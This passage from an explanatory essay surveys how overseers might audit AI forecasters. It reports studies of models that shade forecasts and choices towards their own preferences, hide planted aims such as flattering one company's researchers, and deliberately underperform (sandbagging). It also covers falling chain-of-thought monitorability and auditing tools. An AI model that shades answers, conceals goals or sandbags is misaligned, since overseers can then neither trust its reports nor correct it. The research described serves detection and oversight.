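GPT-5.5 misled users in a different task, in which it had to choose at random between two leisure activities. The correlation between its reported liking for an activity and how often it chose that activity was 0.82. Access to a clock, which it could have used for randomness, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before assigning digits to activities. A coin-flipping tool reduced it to 0.14, probably because heads naturally means the first option. An overseer might similarly get less slanted forecasts by making the system commit to a method before it learns who would benefit from the answer.

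One argument is that written reasoning will stay useful to auditors on hard problems, because a model may be unable to solve them without writing out the steps. The argument is weaker for shading, because a system may need many steps to work out an honest probability but can then move the number in its preferred direction with very little further reasoning.

More capable models may also be harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This means a monitor learns less from what Astra writes, not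 that Astra is hiding anything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

### Searching for a planted aim

When researchers plant a hidden aim in a model, they know what an auditor should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave such a model to four teams without telling them the aim. Three teams discovered that the model aimed to exploit flaws in how its training had rewarded it.

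People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced people with an AI auditor that could play thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually would not admit to, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

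The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the target. Its best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered the target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. A tool meant to push the target towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. It made models report faults they did not have, which the auditor then spent time investigating.

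In one of the hidden behaviours, which resembles shading, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to ask who the user was. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

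An auditor of forecasts has the same difficulty. She can easily test whether a system favours its developer by changing a name, but she has to suspect it first. Access to the model is therefore valuable partly as a source of hypotheses, and access to its internals sometimes provides them too. For one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that lists the concepts active in the network raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But with two of the tools that used only the model's text, the auditor succeeded in 15.

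AuditBench does not measure false alarms, since every model has a planted behaviour and auditors are not penalised for wrong guesses. These behaviours may also be easier to detect than aims that arise in ordinary training, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in the network. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, ranging from an average of 22.2% for the hardest group to 51.3% for the easiest, and nobody knows which group a future system would resemble.

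### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A forecaster that can work out the answer but reports 0.5 is *sandbagging*, which means concealing what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors can detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on some tasks. The other team had to identify those two, and received a weaker model it knew to be honest for comparison.

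After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment, though Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tasks. One of the three honest models, Yew, was a copy of the auditors' own comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. They raised their probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%, and lowered it for an honest model from 91% to 49%, just low enough to count as correct. But they also lowered it to 49% for Oak, which was sandbagging on a single computer security task. The table shows what each method revealed.

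| Method | Cedar (sandbagged on most tasks) | Oak (sandbagged on one task) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading its answers | Nothing suspicious | Moderate suspicion | Frequent, including on Yew |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some honest models | A gain of 8 points | Honest models often gained as much |
| Probes for deception | Raised scores on many tasks | No usable signal | Harmless habits such as double negatives |
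| Training on one solved example | Full performance | A gain of 35 points, measured after the game | A gain of 10 points for one honest model |

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. The auditors trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on this because they could not be sure what the probes had learned to detect.

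Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. An overseer who sees only forecasts has the same trouble telling a strong forecaster that shades its reports from a weaker, honest one with the same score. Further training revealed the difference, because a single example restored an ability that Cedar already had. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, since a developer who only wants full performance can train every model without knowing which ones were holding back.

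This remedy is harder to apply to a superhuman forecaster because the examples came from a stronger model that had solved the tasks, and an overseer of the best forecaster available has no such model. She can train on resolved questions instead, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) did with questions about past news events. That study compared five proper scoring rules as training rewards and found that the resulting forecasters differed in calibration, so using a proper scoring rule does not fully determine what the system will learn.

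Training on resolved questions may also fail to improve forecasts on the questions that matter most. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on the others too, but Oak, which sandbagged selectively, improved on the computer-security task only when the researchers trained it on that task. A forecaster that skews only its forecasts about the distant future might likewise keep doing so after training on thousands of questions that resolve within a month. Taylor and colleagues add that a system might perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training.

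The auditors did poorly partly because the other team tried hard to defeat them. In a practice game with simpler models, they caught one of the two sandbagging models, somewhat suspected the other and accused none of the honest models. Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. The researchers also trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to decide when to do it. A model that decided for itself might reveal the decision in its reasoning, or might resist further training more effectively.

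Current models have so far shown little sign of sandbagging spontaneously. In exploratory experiments, Betley and colleagues tried to get models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities because of the models' values, and found no such effect.

### A second model as auditor

An overseer who cannot judge a forecaster herself could ask another strong model to do it, but that model may have its own bias. Betley and colleagues asked a Claude agent to choose the best of four answers to each of several mathematical questions. One model had written all the answers, and the researchers had labelled them at random with the names of four models. An unbiased grader would have chosen each label 25% of the time. The agent chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. In a separate test on general questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers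 told the agent to load only the columns it needed for a fair assessment.

The bias did not appear in *Structured but Fragile* (2026), where four models graded plans for defending computer networks. Attaching the grader's own name to another model's plan left the plan's score unchanged on average over 108 comparisons. An overseer would still be sensible to remove names before asking one model to assess another, and to choose an auditor from a different developer.

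She could also set the two models against each other. In a *debate*, two strong systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one system gives a 0.46 chance that a bridge will open on time and its rival argues for 0.30. The rival might point out that the first forecast assumes an unusually strong link between finishing the foundations early and opening on time. The judge may never have thought of this, but she can look up how often earlier bridges opened on time after their foundations were finished early. But if the disagreement depends on something she cannot check, she may choose whichever system argues better. The rival also has to be willing and able to expose the error. Like the theorems on comparing two experts, a debate offers little protection if both systems are wrong in the same way.

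The forecasts that Bansal and colleagues collected show that this can happen. They tested five models from four developers and concluded that all five underestimate large changes. When an experiment improved a program's score by two standard deviations, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had predicted only about 1.2. But this comparison groups the forecasts by outcome, which makes any uncertain forecaster look wrong, as with the sunny days in the two cities.

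If an overseer instead groups the forecasts by what the models predicted, the published figures imply the opposite error. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, and for the other four models it averaged between 0.6 and 0.75. All five models predicted changes that were too large, given how well they could forecast. Multiplying each of Opus 5.5's predictions by 0.8 would have lowered its mean squared error by about 5%. An overseer could find this correction by comparing predictions with results, but not by comparing the models with each other, because they all made the same mistake.

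## What the records of working AI forecasters show

Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can look for corrections like the one to Claude Opus 5.5's predictions. Public tournaments now produce such records for hundreds of AI forecasters answering questions about real events. These records show how the best systems compare with the best human forecasters, and whether a less skilled observer can still improve the systems' forecasts.

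### Level with the best people

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half ("market questions") come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. It compares the systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

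The top system, from Cassi AI, was tested against the superforecasters for equal accuracy. The test gave p = 0.41, so a gap like the observed one would often arise by luck if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they are also compatible with a modest gap. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

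It also warns that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes this its main objection and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees about the dates. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently reported no results by early December.

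The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by asking ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, the same new questions as the AI systems. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. To score the bot team on a question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. The table combines results from *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

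| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% less. Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

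AI systems have also started to win open contests. On 5 September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants and covered events over four months. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it, and that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with one of the competing companies, compares such successes to exhibition results.

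On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people, but not clearly better. An ordinary overseer is already a weaker forecaster than these systems, but a team of top forecasters is not.

### A correction that needs no expertise

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models give probabilities too close to 0.5, perhaps 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. The researchers correct this with *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the logarithm of each forecast's odds by a number fitted to past outcomes, may add a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. With a multiplier of 1.5 and no constant, 0.8 becomes 0.89, 0.9 becomes 0.96, and 0.5 is unchanged.

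The method resembles calibeating but fits a single smooth curve instead of correcting each reported number separately. An overseer needs only past forecasts and their outcomes to use it, so if it helps, she can improve the forecasts without knowing anything about the questions.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of early 2025 bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The residual condition with ε = 0.05 allows an improvement of at most 0.0025, so the bots fell far short of that standard.

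Forecasts from newer models may need less correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear overall gain from recalibrating a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although preliminary tests showed small gains for another model, Kimi K2.5. Bot makers in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament disagreed about whether such adjustments help.

In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winning bot makers said they limited how extreme their bots' probabilities could be, and those who did tended to score higher. The limits probably help because a bot occasionally misreads a question and is almost certain of the wrong answer. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, one such mistake can cancel a whole season's gains. A forecaster can therefore be too cautious on most questions and too confident on a few.

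### Mixing in people and prices

Two equally accurate forecasters can almost always improve each other. If one reports p, the other reports q and the outcome is y, then

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½·(p − y)² + ½·(q − y)² − ¼·(p − q)².

Averaging the two forecasts therefore gives a better Brier score than the AI's forecast alone whenever the person's score is worse than the AI's by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the mean squared difference is 0.01, so averaging helps as long as the person scores less than 0.005 worse than the AI. If they score the same, averaging improves the score by 0.0025.

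So superforecasters can improve an AI system that is on par with them, unless the two give nearly the same forecasts. Under logarithmic scoring, the average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the average of their scores. In the Metaculus results, an equal mixture of the Pros' and bots' probabilities would therefore have beaten the bots by at least 0.6 points in spring 2026 and 0.13 in the summer. These minimum gains are small, and the Pros' lead may have been luck. But every question on which the teams disagree adds to the minimum gain, and in the spring they often disagreed. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

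A much weaker forecaster makes a stronger one's forecast worse if she gives her own opinion equal weight. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. The evidence that AI systems improve people's forecasts is better than the evidence that people improve AI forecasts. The review of Metaculus analyses cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

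An overseer who reads several forecasts and then decides for herself may also do worse than one who averages them. Alur and colleagues asked a language model to weigh a set of forecasts and choose a final number. The model was less accurate than the simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it looked up the facts on which the forecasts disagreed. In Murphy's preliminary tests, even this version did worse than averaging.

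An overseer can get corrections more easily from market prices, because she can look them up. Alur and colleagues tested AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from a heavily traded prediction market. The market price was more accurate than the system, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A person with no forecasting skill could therefore have improved the system's forecasts by moving them towards the price. The system also contained information that the traders had missed.

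The market price is less useful if the system already relies on it. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and did no better or worse than the market. The system's explanations listed market data among its main sources. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability at a little over 90% and the AI at one point put it below 90%. On that one decision, the superforecasters' squared error was about 0.01 lower than the AI's. The test began with the November 2024 meeting, and the Fed makes about eight decisions a year, so the test is far too small to establish that people can reliably find the market's errors.

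### Whether forecasters improve on the price they see

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A forecaster can simply copy that price, so the test shows whether the forecaster's own work improves on it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price each was shown. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

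Readers can check parts of the analysis. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, adds back the average difficulty and converts the result into a *Brier Index*. The index is 100·(1 − √B), where B is a Brier score, so always reporting 0.5 gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. Murphy gives the same formula. Adding the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 to the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives B = 0.0596 and an index of 75.6, which matches the published leaderboard.

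However, the main finding does not quite match the test behind it, because the scoring uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, not the older price that the forecasters saw. On 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would therefore have scored about 0.0076 worse than the benchmark and might have been counted among the 442. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference for systems with tools, since they can look it up. Another count gives a fairer comparison with the price that the forecasters saw. In that count, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) scored no better than a copy of that price.

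The same mismatch makes it harder for any entry to show an advantage. Cassi's best entry beat the newer price by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). If the older price was worse by the usual amount on their questions, their leads over it were about 0.030 and 0.025. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already ranked high on the same leaderboard.

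One AI system may therefore improve on the market, but most produce forecasts that are less accurate than the market price they were given. Without the price, the institute's own basic language models had a median index of 51.5, barely better than always reporting 0.5. With the price they reached 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. An overseer could have improved those forecasts by replacing them with the market price.

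Murphy's smaller study found similar results. On 200 market questions, his system scored 2.3 index points higher than the market price. xAI's Grok and another system, Foresight, scored 1.9 and 0.6 points lower than the price on the half of the questions that each had answered. None of these differences was significant. On questions about data series, where the benchmark was a simple base rate instead of a price, Murphy's system clearly beat the benchmark, by 4.5 points.

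Trading profits are another kind of evidence, because a trader who reliably makes money must know something that isn't reflected in the price. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of doing that is at most about 1 in 55,000, whatever the strategy. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and bettors who lost their $35 don't make the news. If several hundred thousand people gambled that boldly, luck alone could produce a few such winners.

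### Leaked answers and unstable rankings

Researchers often test forecasters on questions that have already resolved, because they get results at once. The forecaster must not have access to the outcomes, since one that did would look unimprovable to every auditor. But outcomes may be in a model's training data, and a search tool may return an article written after the event. Alur and colleagues credit 2025 work by Daniel Paleka and co-authors with showing how hard it is to enforce a cutoff date.

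Developers filter search results by date and have a second model look for leaks, but some leaks get through. In Murphy's audit, 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters contained information from after the cutoff. If a system reads twenty results for each question and the leaks are spread evenly, about a quarter of its questions will have at least one leak. Most leaks may be harmless, since later information does not always reveal the outcome, but a few clear ones can change a system's score by more than the small gaps between the leading forecasters.

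The claim that AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters is based on a test of this kind, in which it scored 0.108 and they scored 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* considers this the most careful of several such claims, but does not accept any of them as conclusive. It is more critical of a system by Phan and colleagues, which scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which its developers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result.

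Live tournaments avoid leaks, but their rankings are unstable. In Murphy's data, differences in difficulty between questions explain 62% of the variation in scores, so forecasters that answer different questions are hard to compare. Luck has a large effect on scores even when the questions are identical. Murphy's system scored 0.1 index points below the market price on one batch of 100 market questions and 5.1 above it on another from two weeks later. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the average scores of the top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, while the confidence interval for a single bot was typically about 8.5 points wide.

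The superforecasters' place on ForecastBench depends on only 57 resolved market questions, none of which the AI systems answered. Their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty used to calculate it had risen by 37%. This does not affect the order of the forecasters, but a reader comparing the old and new indexes could mistake the drop for a loss of skill.

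### Forecasts of AI progress

The clearest candidate for an error that people could have foreseen is underestimating the speed of AI progress. The top human and AI forecasters have done this every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Its example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year.

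An earlier tournament shows the same tendency in people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that then occurred, and the experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

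These averages are weak evidence of bias because they cover only outcomes that occurred, like the sunny days in the two cities. Selecting cases of rapid progress also favours forecasters who expected more of it. To establish a bias, an auditor would need to include the forecasts of rapid progress that turned out wrong.

Some experts attribute the forecasters' errors to a single mistake that affected many questions, rather than to bias. Suppose ten AI milestones will all occur if research speeds up, and none will occur otherwise. If research has a 10% chance of speeding up, a forecaster who gives each milestone a 10% chance is calibrated. But one time in ten, all the milestones will occur and the forecaster will look badly wrong. An overseer who responded by raising every later forecast would make those forecasts worse if progress then returned to its earlier pace.

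A run of errors in the same direction is not decisive either, because it can happen by luck. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high each year, they would be too low four years in a row in about one field out of sixteen. Metaculus's spring tournament covered 17 subjects, so luck alone would produce about one such run on average.

The other reading is that the usual method fails for questions about AI. Good forecasters start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened, and adjust only slightly for what is new. On AI questions, they might do better with general trends such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. AI forecasters may also have learned to rely on base rates, since tournaments reward it. In the autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 winners said their bots calculated base rates rigorously,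 compared with 7% of the lower half.

The feedback available to forecasters supports this second reading. A single surprise about the pace of research can explain the errors in every forecast made before it, but forecasters in 2025 and 2026 already knew about the earlier misses and could have raised their estimates. If their estimates were still too low, an observer with no special knowledge could have predicted the direction of the error, which epistemic efficiency rules out. The evidence suggests a correctable bias but does not establish one, because the published examples are only a selection and there were few independent surprises.

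An overseer could settle the matter by choosing a correction in advance, such as doubling the odds of every AI milestone, and scoring it on later questions. Doubling the odds would raise a 5% forecast to about 9.5%. If 9.5% were right, she would need around 170 independent questions before the difference reached two standard errors.

Telling the system to be bolder is not enough. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to assume rapid AI progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what that progress would lead to.

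### Questions that resolve late or never

Nearly all the evidence about AI forecasters concerns ordinary questions that resolve within months. Policymakers more often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

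Conditional forecasts are hard to audit because an overseer can score one only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, she has to ask 4,000 questions to get the 400 outcomes she needs to detect a tilt of 0.05. The scored cases may also be unusual, since whatever made the unlikely condition come true may also have affected the outcome being forecast.

The overseer may not be able to learn what a decision would cause even from an accurate conditional forecast. A weak economy might help the opposition win an election and then stay weak after the opposition takes office. A forecaster could correctly predict a weak economy if the opposition wins, even though the opposition would not have caused it. To find the election's effect, the overseer would have to compare the actual economy with the one that would have followed a different result. No record contains both, which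 is also true of the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs.

Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what each choice causes and check an AI's causal forecasts. They can also replay the same position many times and compare the forecast probability with how often the event happens, which is impossible in the real world. The results will be useful if the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in the game and in reality, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

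The outcomes of long-range forecasts may arrive too late to help an overseer evaluate them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this claim rigorously. Until the outcomes arrive, an overseer can run consistency checks, but a system can pass them by answering from a coherent but false probability distribution.

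Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that FutureSearch's system, after five minutes of research, gave a 7% probability that the rate of common colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for well over a decade. Even then there may be no clear answer, because the country does not routinely count colds, a problem mentioned in the system's explanation.
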